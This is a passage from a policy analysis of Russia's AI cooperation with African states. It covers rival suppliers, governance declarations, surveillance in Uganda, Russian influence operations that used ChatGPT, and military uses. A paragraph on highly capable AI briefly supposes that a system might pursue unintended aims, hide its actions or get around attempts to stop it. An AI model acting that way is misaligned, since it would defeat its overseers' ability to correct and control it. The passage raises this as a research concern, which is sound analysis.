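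**The European Union** offers fewer chips and more supporting infrastructure and advice. Its €150 billion package for Africa also covers energy, transport and health, so the total doesn't show how much goes to AI. It has helped to finance Medusa, an undersea cable between southern Europe and North Africa. Italy and UNDP opened an AI centre in Rome in 2025 to connect African start-ups with computing power and investors. EU projects usually come with rules on procurement and personal data. These rules slow projects down, but a country writing its first data-protection law may welcome the advice.

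**The Gulf states** have money, energy and growing stocks of American chips. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced $1 billion for AI infrastructure and services in Africa. This is the clearest AI-specific sum any government has offered the continent, and it is one-sixtieth the size of the Kigali fund. The Emirates need the US government's permission for their most advanced chips, so African customers of Emirati companies depend indirectly on American policy.

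**India** competes on price and openness. Ethiopia built its national digital ID with MOSIP, free software from an Indian university that any government can inspect and change. Digital ID isn't AI, but an AI service that pays out farm subsidies needs a reliable way to identify farmers. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras opened a campus in Zanzibar in 2023, where students can take a degree in data science and AI in English, without leaving East Africa or spending a preparatory year learning Russian.

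Russia does not match the largest of these offers in money or chips. Its offer is more like India's, with university places and free models.

### Egypt deals with nearly everyone

Egypt, one of the larger states, has turned to several of these partners for the resources to carry out its second national AI strategy. The strategy, from January 2025, aims for 30,000 AI specialists and more than 250 AI companies by 2030.

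Huawei opened a cloud centre in Cairo in 2024, launched an Arabic language model alongside it, and said it would invest $300 million over five years. Cassava's plan would bring American-designed Nvidia chips to Egypt. The EU agreed in 2025 to let Egyptian researchers take part in Horizon Europe, its main research programme, on nearly the same terms as Europeans. Khazna, an Emirati data-centre company, announced a $250 million project near Cairo with an Egyptian partner in 2022. Egyptian engineers at a government research centre have also built a national Arabic model, Karnak.

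Russia's largest role is in electricity. Rosatom, its state nuclear company, is building four 1,200-megawatt reactors at El Dabaa on Egypt's Mediterranean coast. In the summer of 2024, Egypt cut power to households for up to three hours a day because it was short of gas. If the first reactor starts around 2028 as planned, Russia may help Egyptian AI more by powering data centres than by supplying a model.

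Egypt joined the Moscow summit and its presidency publicised the three documents, but Egypt kept all its other arrangements. The AI declaration doesn't appear to call for giving them up.

### Bargaining power or a patchwork?

African leaders present this practice as a matter of independence. Ndayishimiye said in Moscow that Africa can choose its partners, according to The Rio Times' *Burundi's President Co-Chairs Moscow Summit* (2026). Competition between suppliers also gives governments bargaining power. Suppose Egypt's health ministry wants an Arabic assistant for nurses. If only Huawei can host it, Huawei sets the price. If a Gulf company and an American one also bid, the ministry can ask each to train 50 local engineers, keep patient records in Egypt and hand over the adapted model when the contract ends. Having several suppliers also protects a country if sanctions or a quarrel with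 one government cut off a supplier.

The same purchases can leave a country with systems that don't work together. Huawei's AI chips use different software from Nvidia's, so engineers often have to rework a program tuned for one to use it on the other. Somebody also has to build and maintain connections between systems if the nurses' assistant runs on Huawei's cloud, the hospital records use a format that a European-funded project chose, and the ID system comes from a third supplier. Each system needs its own security updates and trained staff. In a ministry with six good engineers, this work can take up most of their time.

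Partners may also object to one another. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the Emirati company agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. G42 had to make this choice even though it had far more money than most African ministries. An African government that wants the newest American chips could also be asked to drop Huawei, or a Russian supplier under sanctions.

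Which effect is stronger probably depends mostly on how many capable people a government already has. Egypt can compare bids, write technical conditions and refuse a poor offer. Burundi, with a much smaller civil service and little electricity, may have to accept whichever pilot project comes with its own funding, and then another from a different partner.

The Kigali declaration contains a partial remedy, since its signatories promised common data formats and shared regional data centres. If five small states bought computing power together and required every supplier to let them move their data and models elsewhere, they could bargain more like Egypt does. They would need a joint budget and would have to agree for a few years on where to put the data centre.

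## How does it fit the dispute over who sets the rules for AI?

The AI declaration leaves most rule-making to individual states and calls on them not to discriminate between suppliers. None of its published passages gives an international body the job of writing AI rules. Russia has argued for a similar approach elsewhere, and it leaves African governments free to pursue their own plans through the AU and the UN.

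### Who should decide?

Governments disagree about who should decide what tests a powerful model must pass, what companies may do with people's data and who pays when a system causes harm.

Supporters of the United Nations point to its wide membership and to the General Assembly, where Burundi has one vote, the same as the United States. AI also crosses borders. A hospital in Malawi can use a model trained in the United States and hosted in Ireland, and the UN is one of the few places where all three governments meet as equals. But UN members take a long time to agree, and the Assembly's resolutions on AI don't bind them.

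Smaller groups of like-minded states can agree on stricter rules. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up a binding AI treaty. The EU ratified it in May 2026, and Canada, Israel and Japan have signed it, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database. The G7, a group of rich democracies, instead relies on a voluntary code for AI developers. Companies have been able to report publicly on how they follow it since February 2025, according to the Hiroshima AI Process' *News & Updates*. But outsiders that want to sell in these markets may have to follow rules they had no part in writing. No African state helped to negotiate the Council of Europe treaty, and Russia had left the organisation in 2022.

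Courts and regulators can enforce national law, and in a democracy voters can replace the people who write it. National law can also fit local conditions. In *Priorities for Africa*, a brief for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, Tombe and Kilungu (2026) argue that global governance alone is insufficient and that African states need stronger regional and national responses. But a foreign AI company may choose to leave a small country's market rather than change a product for it.

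The remaining option is to rely on the companies and countries that build the strongest models to set the rules. They understand the models best and can change them immediately, and outsiders often need their help to test the models properly. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading models, and two governments can reach one faster than 193 can. At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The obvious objection is that the builders would be judging their own products, and most of the people affected would have no say.

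Governments use several of these routes at once. The New Delhi Declaration, from an AI summit that India hosted in February 2026, has 91 endorsements, according to The Tribune's *Global support swells for New Delhi AI Declaration*. On 16 July 2026, Russia and ten African states were among 29 countries that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The organization's headquarters will be in Shanghai.

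The ten African founders are fewer than one in five of the continent's states. China has also promised AI support over the next five years to developing countries, including African Union members, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

### Moscow, Rio and Kigali compared

Two earlier texts give context for the AI declaration. One is the statement on AI governance that BRICS leaders adopted in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. BRICS includes Russia, Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa. The other is the Kigali declaration of April 2025, reproduced by AI Expo Africa, which Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa all signed.

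| Point | AI declaration | BRICS statement | Kigali declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty and national law | Developers should obey the law of "the countries where their technologies are used" | AI governance must operate "under national regulatory frameworks and the UN Charter" | "Sovereignty, inclusivity, and diversity" in African AI |
| Standards | "compatible and non-discriminatory approaches" | "interoperable standards and protocols" | "standardized data formats" |
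| Market access | "fair access to markets" | Standards must not become "barriers to market entry" | "Africa-first" approach to buying AI |
| Human rights and personal data | Compliance with data-protection law (RIA Novosti's paraphrase) | "the right to privacy, protection of personal data" | "human dignity, rights, freedoms" |
| Safety and risk management | "risk management"; concern about misuse | "both immediate and long-term risks" | "Safeguards must be implemented to prevent harm" |

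All three texts favour sovereignty, but they mean slightly different things by it. The leaders in Moscow and Rio were mainly concerned with each state's right to make and apply its own law. The Kigali signatories also wanted African countries to bring their rules closer together. They promised a framework for sending data across borders and national policies in line with the Continental AI Strategy. If Kenya and Uganda had different rules on moving hospital records abroad, the Moscow principle would require a supplier to obey both. The Kigali approach would encourage the two governments to make their rules compatible.

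The BRICS statement is the clearest about who should write standards, which it says must involve the public sector, standards organisations and specialised UN agencies. The quoted clause of the AI declaration does not assign the work to anyone. The Kigali text is mostly about data formats and encryption.

The Moscow and Kigali texts could clash over market access, because a Russian company that lost a contract under the "Africa-first" promise might call that unfair. Neither text is a treaty, so the company couldn't sue under either one. Governments could also argue that choosing what a ministry buys for itself is separate from deciding who may sell in the country. The World Trade Organization (WTO) makes roughly this distinction, since its main rules on equal treatment exempt most government purchasing.

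Human rights are the biggest gap in what Russian agencies quoted from the AI declaration. RIA Novosti mentions data protection as an area where companies should obey local law, but companies could meet that clause even where the law is weak. The BRICS leaders called for independent audits to guard against biased systems, noting that these most often harm groups including women, minorities and people with disabilities. The Kigali text includes rights and freedoms among its guiding principles. The full Moscow text may contain something similar. If it doesn't, a citizen whose own government misuses AI would find more support in the other two texts.

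Some of the Moscow declaration's wording is very close to that of the BRICS leaders' text. The BRICS leaders wanted "transparency over AI model inputs and outputs", and the Moscow standards clause, as quoted by RIA Novosti, covers the transparency and explainability of models' "input and output data". Both texts connect AI with decent work, digital literacy and critical thinking. The Kigali declaration also shares terms with the Moscow one, including explainability, consumer protection and intellectual property.

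Russian diplomats worked on both texts, so the negotiators in Moscow may have copied from the BRICS statement. But Egyptian, Ethiopian or South African officials could have brought the same phrases, and most of this vocabulary was common in international documents well before 2025. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which its member states adopted in 2021, already covers transparency, explainability, privacy and digital literacy. Only the drafts or an account from a negotiator would show where a particular phrase came from.

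### Why "non-discriminatory" matters under sanctions

The standards clause is politically useful to Russia, which is under Western sanctions. If 48 African delegations support "non-discriminatory" standards and "fair access to markets", Russian diplomats can present the exclusion of Russian companies as a breach of a widely shared principle. The final declaration makes a broader argument against sanctions. Xinhua reported that it opposes "unilateral coercive measures", the usual diplomatic term for sanctions that the UN Security Council has not approved.

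The clause can't lift those sanctions or make African banks willing to pay Sber. It could help in a more limited case, where an African regulator is writing conditions for AI suppliers and a Western partner suggests excluding all Russian products. An official could then answer that her government had agreed to judge the product and not its country of origin.

Governments could still keep foreign software out of their most sensitive systems. WTO rules forbid technical regulations that discriminate against imports, but allow exceptions for essential security interests. Russia itself relied on the security exception in a dispute over Ukrainian goods in transit, and a WTO panel accepted its defence in 2019. Although its diplomats ask for an open market, Russia has barred its state bodies since January 2025 from using foreign software in their most important critical systems.

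African governments have their own reasons to like the clause's principle of equal treatment, whoever proposes it. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, including most of Africa. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. Until then, a university in Dakar with no connection to any conflict faced the prospect of waiting behind buyers in Western Europe.

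Testing is another reason. Suppose a Rwandan company develops software that finds eye disease in photographs and wants to sell it in Europe. It would have to meet the EU's rules on AI and medical devices, which require a lot of documents and specialist advice. A large German company would face the same rules but could spread the cost over many products. The rules can therefore keep the Rwandan company out even if they apply equally to everyone. The BRICS leaders addressed this problem more directly than the Moscow clause does by warning against barriers for "smaller companies and developing economies".

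### The ethics code and its African signatories

Russia has been trying to win foreign support for its approach to AI since well before the Moscow summit. Its longest-running effort is the AI Code of Ethics, a voluntary set of principles from 2021. The AI Alliance, an industry group, wrote it with academics and with support from the Ministry of Economic Development and the Russian government's Analytical Center. Sber and Yandex were among the first to sign, according to the AI Alliance's *New participants join AI Code of Ethics at AI Ethics Forum*.

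African organisations began to join the Artificial Intelligence Code at the forum alongside the second Russia–Africa summit in July 2023. The AI Alliance's *At the Russia-Africa forum, 15 foreign companies joined the Artificial Intelligence Code* (2023) lists participants from 12 countries. The Kenyan broadcaster KBC reported that "12 African countries" had signed, but the signatories were companies, and two of the 12 countries they came from were Cyprus and Israel.

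In June 2025 another 33 organisations signed the code, from 22 countries, ten of them in Africa. By then it had more than 900 signatories, over 80 of them foreign, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025).

The AI Alliance (2025) has published the names of the foreign signatories. The African ones fall mainly into three groups:

- small technology and consulting companies;
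- associations and non-profits, such as Digital Niger, the Nuru Trust Network and the African and Francophone Agency for AI;
- universities and research institutes, including Kampala International University and Ethiopia's University of Gondar.

No African state or ministry appears on the list. The only ministry on it seems to be Syria's, judging by the order of the entries. The most official African signatory is probably the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute, a government research body. Its signature carries more weight than a consulting company's but doesn't commit Ethiopia to the code.

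The list also makes foreign support look a little broader than it is, because four organisations appear twice and one of the foreign names is Sber's own bank in Belarus. Both the English and Russian versions misname Burundi as Burgundy. These small errors suggest that nobody checks the list very carefully.

Signing requires little of an organisation. The Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice*, a promotional article, attributes the code's appeal partly to its voluntary nature and presents AI ethics officers as a distinctive feature of the Russian model. A small company in Lagos may have signed because it agrees with the principles, or because it met possible Russian customers at the event. The number of signatories is weak evidence that the Russian approach has spread in Africa, because it doesn't show why they signed.

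Other Russian AI projects have involved fewer Africans. In December 2024 the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state fund, announced an AI alliance of more than 20 companies from six BRICS countries, none of them in Africa, according to Global Village Space's *Russia announces BRICS+AI alliance*. In May 2026 Russia and its partners in the Eurasian Economic Union signed a joint statement on responsible AI, according to TV BRICS's *EAEU countries adopt joint statement on responsible development of AI* (2026). On that occasion, too, Putin described Russia as one of the few countries building "sovereign platforms" for AI.

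Russian diplomats link this campaign to exports. In December 2025 the foreign ministry's leadership met to discuss how to defend Russia's approaches to AI in international negotiations. The participants also stressed the demand for "promoting the domestic experience and solutions" in developing countries, according to Interfax's *Russia for mutually profitable cooperation with foreign countries in AI sphere* (2025). American and Chinese officials also promote rules and products together.

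Slides on "science diplomacy" from Russia's Ministry of Economic Development are hard to reconcile with the summit's language about equal partners. The ministry divided the world into three groups. It listed the United States and China as leaders and Russia among the countries trying to catch up. It put Africa among the "consumer countries", which it described as having no AI solutions of their own and following one of the leaders. That description is inaccurate, since engineers have built models in Uganda, Nigeria and Egypt. The slides also contradict Putin's claim that Russia belongs in the top three.

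### How Russia and African states have acted at the UN

Russia and most African governments say they want the UN at the centre of AI governance, but they have disagreed about how much it should do. In September 2024 the General Assembly was about to adopt the Pact for the Future, which included plans for two new UN bodies on AI. Russia proposed a late amendment stating that the UN must not intervene in matters within states' domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7. The African states evidently cared more about getting the pact adopted than about Russia's argument over sovereignty.

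The Assembly set up the two AI bodies in August 2025, without a vote:

- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. It assesses the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year, but can't tell governments what to do.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together for discussion. Its first two meetings were to take place in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

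In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. Russia and many African states voted in favour, and Tunisia abstained. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and American diplomats called the panel an overreach by the UN. Supporting the panel was easy for Moscow because it has no power over Russian policy and one of its members is Andrei Neznamov of Sber, who has led the work on the ethics code. Several African scientists are also members.

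African researchers have used the Dialogue to argue for a distinct African position. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* refers to Africa's "unique approach to AI development" and to opportunities and challenges that differ from those elsewhere. The Observatory is a research group and doesn't represent African governments, but its submission shows that African contributions to the UN debate go beyond support for Russia, China or the West.

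Russia is more cautious about UN discussion of military AI. In December 2024 it was one of only two states to vote against a General Assembly resolution on the subject. It still responded to the resolution's request for national views with *Документ Российской Федерации во исполнение резолюции ГА ООН 79/239*, in which it said it wanted further discussion in specialised forums. Russia has long preferred the group of government experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva. That group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result, whereas a majority in the General Assembly can pass a resolution over Russia's objections.

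In Rio, Russia and the other BRICS members said that duplication in global AI governance must be avoided "at all costs", but a year later Russia helped to create another international AI body, China's new organisation. Its members could argue that it supports the UN's work, since its founding agreement upholds the purposes of the UN Charter and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). But small African foreign ministries now have another set of meetings to follow, perhaps with no extra staff.

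### What about highly capable AI?

The published passages of the AI declaration add something on the misuse of AI but almost nothing on the risks of highly capable systems. RIA Novosti quoted two passages on AI risks, besides seven on other subjects. Like the passage on work, these two very probably come from the AI declaration, though the agency didn't specify which declaration it was quoting.

In one of them, the leaders express concern about people misusing AI to spread misleading information, attack critical infrastructure and harm the economy or people's welfare. They also want to share experience in finding and reducing such risks, RIA Novosti reported. For example, if criminals used AI to break into the control system of a power station in Ghana, engineers there could tell their counterparts in Senegal how the attack worked.

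The other passage is about labels and watermarks for AI-generated content. A label tells people that a picture or recording came from AI, while a watermark can be a hidden pattern that software detects. RIA Novosti quotes the leaders as stressing the importance of "universal rules" and of open, preferably automatic ways to identify such content. This is more ambitious than the "compatible" approaches they support elsewhere, because it implies the same rules everywhere. It would be useful if an editor in Nairobi could check a video with one free tool, whichever company's model made it. But people who want to deceive voters can use a model that adds no watermark, so a missing watermark wouldn't prove that a video was real.

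Researchers have different concerns about highly capable AI. A system might pursue aims its developers didn't intend, hide what it was doing or get around attempts to stop it. Rules for these risks usually involve testing a model before release, protecting its weights from theft and deciding in advance when to halt its development. The term "risk management" in the standards clause could cover such measures, but the clause doesn't mention any of them.

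The BRICS statement says a little more. It calls for humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight" and includes a paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. But the main danger that paragraph identifies is that a few actors could control AGI and make everyone else dependent on them. It doesn't mention humans losing control of the system itself.

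The Kigali signatories approached the subject indirectly, by citing the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris and endorsing an African scientific panel to study AI's risks as well as its opportunities. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, in which Russia did not take part, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had joined other governments in warning that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

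Russia's ethics code is more explicit than the published Moscow passages. It recommends that developers work together to identify threats from "strong" AI (roughly, AGI) and says the state should control its use. Negotiators could have borrowed this wording for the AI declaration.

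## Could the cooperation serve surveillance, influence operations or war?

The declaration's limit to civilian use would probably not stop Russian AI from serving surveillance, influence operations or war. The limit defines what the leaders agreed to cooperate on, and the published passages don't ban anything else. A Russian company already supplies a vehicle-tracking system to the Ugandan police, and Russian operators have used AI to write propaganda for African readers. The clearest evidence of AI use by Russian forces in Africa concerns propaganda, not weapons.

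A government can also repurpose a civilian system for security later, as Uganda did with its national ID cards. Bloomberg's *Uganda's Sweeping Surveillance State Is Built on National ID Cards* describes reporters' year-long investigation into how President Yoweri Museveni's government used the system to target opponents.

### Surveillance

A face-recognition system finds a face in a camera image and converts it into a list of numbers. It compares this list with those of stored photographs, perhaps from a police watchlist, and reports a match if two are similar enough. Lowering the similarity required for a match catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. If cameras in a capital scanned 200,000 faces a day and wrongly matched one in 10,000, the police would get 20 false alarms daily. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST found that many such programs produced false matches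 far more often for East and West African faces than for Eastern European ones.

Communications monitoring happens inside the networks of phone and internet companies. Interception equipment copies a target's calls and messages to the authorities. Deep packet inspection examines internet traffic as it passes, so the operator can record or block it. Encryption hides a message's content, but usually not which service a phone contacted or when. AI can transcribe and sort recorded calls, which lets a small team search thousands of hours of them.

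The best-documented Russian deployment is Uganda's Intelligent Transport Management System. In July 2021, the government announced an agreement with the Russian company Joint Stock Company Global Security, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2023). President Museveni had called for electronic number plates after unidentified people on motorcycles killed several prominent figures.

The new plates contain radio chips. Roadside cameras read the plate number, record the time and place, and check the number against databases such as police watchlists. The Independent's *How Uganda’s Digital Number Plates Became Spy Tools* (2025) describes how the police run the system from their camera command centre. The system combines Russian plates with cameras from China's Huawei, which sold Uganda a $126 million network in 2019.

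Parliament Watch, a Ugandan site that covers parliament, reports that the authorities had issued more than 300,000 plates by late 2025. The company can keep up to 80% of the fines the system generates, which gives it a reason to want more fines. The authorities credit the system with recovering 32 stolen vehicles and 13 motorcycles in Kampala, a modest result given that police recorded 999 vehicle thefts nationwide in 2024.

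Joel Ssenyonyi, the leader of the opposition in parliament, told The Independent that the plates are for tracking Museveni's opponents. The newspaper gives no example of police using plate data against a particular politician, so this remains an allegation. But the system could clearly be used to track opponents. Brian Byaruhanga of CIPESA, an African digital-rights organisation, explained that such cameras and plates can be used to follow people, find where they meet and map their networks.

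The company rejects the accusation. Damir Makhmutov, who runs its Ugandan business, said the police and the transport ministry fully control the data, according to Sanyu FM's *New Number Plate Company Refutes Reports of Data Privacy Violation*. He said the company supplies tools and support and has no access to government data. But a police source told The Independent in 2025 that the system was still largely in a trial phase and that the Russian company controlled key parts. An independent check of who can log in and what they can see would help settle the dispute.

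Ugandan politicians are asking whether the system works and why it costs so much. In October 2026 members of parliament asked why the project's cost had risen from $123 million in the feasibility estimate to $257 million in the financial model, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). Parliament Watch puts the project's value at $408 million. *Russian firm JSC tables agreement for digital number plates* (Ochwo, 2026) reports that the company gave the committee documents meant to show that its agreement was lawful. The members asked the Auditor General to audit the agreement, according to the Parliament of Uganda. On 28 October, as the Moscow summit opened, Museveni met the committee in Entebbe. He has summoned the company's owners to explain the costs and the plates' performance, allAfrica reports. The system may therefore track people less well than its critics fear.

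The case also shows that calling a system "civilian" reveals little about who operates or supplies it. Uganda's transport ministry officially oversees the system, but the police operate it. The defence minister told parliament that the army's commercial arm had never helped to run it, according to allAfrica. However, Daily Monitor's *Firm behind Uganda 'digital' car plates linked to Russian military* reports that the supplier had previously worked mostly as a military subcontractor, and that reporters found no similar project it had carried out in any country.

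The evidence on Russian communications monitoring is thinner. SORM, Russia's interception system, gives the country's security services direct access to operators' networks. Recorded Future (2025), an American security company, reports that the three largest suppliers of this technology export to Africa and attend trade fairs there. One of them, Protei, makes telecoms systems for operators in "much of central Africa", according to *Surveillance tech provider Protei was hacked, its data stolen* (Dissent, 2025). Protei also sells video-conferencing and ordinary network equipment, so its presence there doesn't prove that an African government bought interception tools from it.

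Other suppliers have a longer record in Africa:

| Supplier's home | Documented example | What the product does |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Global Security's number plates in Uganda | Tracks vehicles |
| China | Huawei's cameras in Uganda; Geedge's network equipment in Ethiopia | Recognises faces and plates; monitors and censors internet traffic |
| Israel | NSO Group's Pegasus, which Ghanaian officials bought | Takes over a target's phone |
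| Western Europe | Hacking Team's spyware in Ethiopia; Amesys' interception system in Gaddafi's Libya | Takes over devices; records internet traffic in bulk |

Huawei's "safe city" project in Uganda includes face recognition, and Rwanda and Zimbabwe have similar smart-city projects, according to Biometric Update's *Fresh concerns over impact of Uganda's expanding digital surveillance*. The information on Geedge comes from 100,000 leaked company documents that ForkLog examined. A Ghanaian court jailed three officials in 2020 over the Pegasus purchase. The Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute, estimated in 2023 that just five African governments were spending more than $1 billion a year on surveillance technology, mostly from Chinese, American, European and Israeli companies. A government that wanted to watch its citizens would not need Russia's help, though a Russian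 offer would give it one more possible supplier.

Ugandan law would apply under the declaration's clause on local law. Article 27 of the constitution protects privacy, and the Data Protection and Privacy Act of 2019 regulates how organisations collect personal data and send it abroad. But the act lets authorities collect data without consent for national security or to investigate crime, which are the purposes the police would give. Enforcement has been uneven, according to Parliament Watch, although the High Court ordered the government in July 2025 to disclose the contracts.

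The African Union's Malabo Convention, a treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, came into force in June 2023. Fifteen states had ratified it by then, but Uganda had not. The convention covers data about state security but lets other laws make exceptions. A narrower rule might protect people better. For example, the police could be required to delete a vehicle's records after 24 hours unless it was on a watchlist. Nobody could then use the deleted records a month later to work out who had attended an opposition meeting.

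### Influence operations

The evidence that Russian operators use AI is strongest for influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a banned ChatGPT account, probably Russian, that was used to write articles and social media posts about African politics. The user mostly wrote prompts in English but sometimes pasted in a manager's instructions in Russian. The articles praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. They often appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he existed.

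The operation did poorly on social media, where its largest known Facebook page had about 3,000 followers, but much better with news organisations. According to Vanguard's *AI ‘expert’ exposed* (2026), Code for Africa, a network of African data journalists and technologists, confirmed 42 Godsin articles. At least 27 websites in eight African countries had published them a total of 77 times, including 45 times on platforms of Independent Media, a large South African group. Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, had also published Godsin's articles and took them down after the researchers contacted it.

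One Godsin article claimed that the United States was secretly helping Orania, an Afrikaner-only town in South Africa. The Sunday Independent retracted the article in October 2025, but a YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers had already repeated its claim. A false article in a real newspaper can therefore reach far more people than the operation's own pages.

OpenAI also banned accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-war Russian media network. Its founder is a former press officer of the Russian defence ministry, according to The Record's *Russian propaganda network uses ChatGPT to plan influence operations in Africa*. One user had ChatGPT edit a proposal for an election-interference team, apparently in Africa, and asked about the electoral process in Burundi, whose president later co-chaired the Moscow summit. Another prompt outlined a campaign in Madagascar that could include inflaming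 protests. The most ambitious plan had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these plans, so they may have remained sales pitches.

The Rybar case also gives a small clue about what AI adds. The user generated seven tweets from one prompt, and six different accounts posted six of them. The most viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 from an account with 827. An account's existing audience therefore probably mattered more than who or what wrote the text.

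A third case involves African Initiative, a Russian news agency that began work in September 2023. Euronews (2025), citing French findings, reported that some of the people running it have ties to Russian intelligence and others used to belong to the Wagner mercenary group. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, published these findings in June 2025 with the British foreign ministry and the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *African initiative*, 2025).

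VIGINUM linked African Initiative to a network of fake news sites with AI-generated text, images and video. The sites ran several thousand articles, largely on film, sport and music, apparently to get other media to link to them, according to Bukedde's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts*. Vanguard reported that African Initiative's own site had more than 18,000 articles but only about 35,000 visits a month. That is about two monthly visits per article, which suggests that producing text was much easier than finding readers.

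Mali is the most contested case because every side there uses AI. In a study published in September 2026, researchers at the Timbuktu Institute in Dakar looked for signs of AI generation, such as unnatural movement and blurred backgrounds. They found synthetic posters from JNIM, a jihadist group affiliated with al-Qaeda, and an invented Tuareg fighter who attacks Russia's forces on TikTok. They considered Russia's Africa Corps, the state-run force that took over from Wagner, the most professional user of AI. Its methods include fake videos and generated comments, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report.

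Some of the study's striking numbers should be read with caution. The institute's director, Bakary Sambe, cited 19 Russian disinformation campaigns in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger since 2018, but that period began well before modern AI tools. A video showing the recapture of Kidal got 4.7 million views, but Sud Quotidien's *In Mali, generative AI joins the information war* reports that a person in Bamako runs the account that posted it. The video praises Malian and Russian forces, but that doesn't prove Russia paid for it. The institute's case against Africa Corps also draws on earlier findings by OpenAI and VIGINUM, so it adds less independent confirmation than it seems to.

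None of these investigations measured whether Africans changed their minds. OpenAI did rate the reach of the Godsin operation, placing it at the low end of category 4 on a six-step scale because its articles got into established media. The closest evidence on credibility comes from a survey experiment by Wack and colleagues (2025) on a Russian-linked site aimed at Americans. After the site began using AI, it published more articles, and the researchers found no loss of credibility.

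Influence campaigns could become more automated. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous groups of AI agents were running influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to work together first, with local staff supplying the language skills and political judgement that models lack. Low internet use in much of Africa limits the direct reach of such campaigns. But journalists, politicians and teachers are more likely to be online, and a false story can spread from them to radio and conversation, where the signs that AI produced it are lost.

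African governments may use the same methods. Schroeder and colleagues describe a government-organised "media army" in Ethiopia, and AI-generated images and music supporting the country's campaign for access to the Red Sea. Help with models in Amharic or Bambara could make such material cheaper to produce and public services easier to use. This is an inference about future cooperation, since the Russian operators OpenAI caught used an American model and needed no agreement with any African state.

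Moscow routinely denies running disinformation campaigns. African Initiative did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the French findings. The news site The South African removed its Godsin article and promised tighter control over paid content.

The declaration's relevant safeguards would be its passages on misuse and on labelling AI content, but a covert operator has no reason to follow them. The user of the Godsin account even asked ChatGPT to avoid em dashes, the long dashes that readers often take as a sign of AI writing. Data-protection law helps if a campaign targets people using their personal data, but it does little against a false article about foreign policy. Checking the author would have helped, because the University of Oslo, where Godsin had supposedly taken a master's degree, told Code for Africa that it had no such programme and no record of such a student.

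Schroeder and colleagues recommend looking for suspicious timing and coordination between accounts rather than judging whether each post is true. They also warn against letting such measures become tools of repression. That is a real danger where the government enforcing them also runs its own propaganda campaigns.

### Military use

Russia's military relationship with Africa is much wider than its work on AI. Putin said Russia had military and military-technical cooperation agreements in force with 45 African states, The Insider reported after the summit. "Military-technical" is the usual Russian term for arms sales and related services. Putin also said Russia trains African soldiers and police officers. Russia's relationships with the 45 states vary widely, and having an agreement doesn't mean that a state hosts Russian troops.

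Russian units operate in Mali, Niger, Burkina Faso and the Central African Republic. The force in Mali, Africa Corps, is under heavy pressure. On 25 April 2026, attacks by JNIM and Tuareg separatists killed the defence minister and drove Malian troops and Africa Corps out of Kidal. In July, insurgents brought down a Russian Mi-24 helicopter, according to The Soufan Center (2026), an American research organisation. That month, the conflict monitor ACLED judged in *Is the Malian military losing against JNIM?* (2026) that Malian troops and Africa Corps did not control the land or main routes around their base at Anefis.

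The Timbuktu Institute links Africa Corps to AI through the force's propaganda. Its researchers mention autonomous weapons only as something the force could adopt, and AI-assisted drones only as a possible way to sharpen targeting. Aerial surveillance would be an obvious use for AI, because software can search drone footage for vehicles much faster than people can. Africa Corps relied heavily on aerial surveillance in Mali, but JNIM changed its movements to avoid it, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Without trusted local informants, the Russians struggled to tell what people on the ground intended. Better image recognition wouldn't solve that problem and could speed up mistaken attacks.

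In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the V2U, a Russian attack drone used in Ukraine, found targets by itself with computer vision. Russia could bring similar weapons to the Sahel, but their use in Ukraine is not evidence that it has.

The Russian government says its forces are in Africa at the invitation of the host governments. The declaration's safeguards would hardly apply to those forces, because the declaration covers civilian use and data-protection laws commonly make exceptions for defence. The Geneva Conventions do apply, and require forces to distinguish fighters from civilians whatever technology they use, but the conventions are hard to enforce. UN investigators concluded that Malian troops and foreign fighters had killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura in 2022, while Mali's government said its troops had killed only armed fighters.

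Training is one area where civilian cooperation could become connected to the war in Ukraine. Two days before the summit, African branches of Amnesty International asked participants to demand that Russia stop recruiting Africans for the war through deception and coercion, The Insider reported. Amnesty says recruiters offer people jobs and then send them to the front. This doesn't show that Russian university courses in AI are involved, but an African ministry sending students or trainees has good reason to check the host institution, the contract and how the participants can return home.

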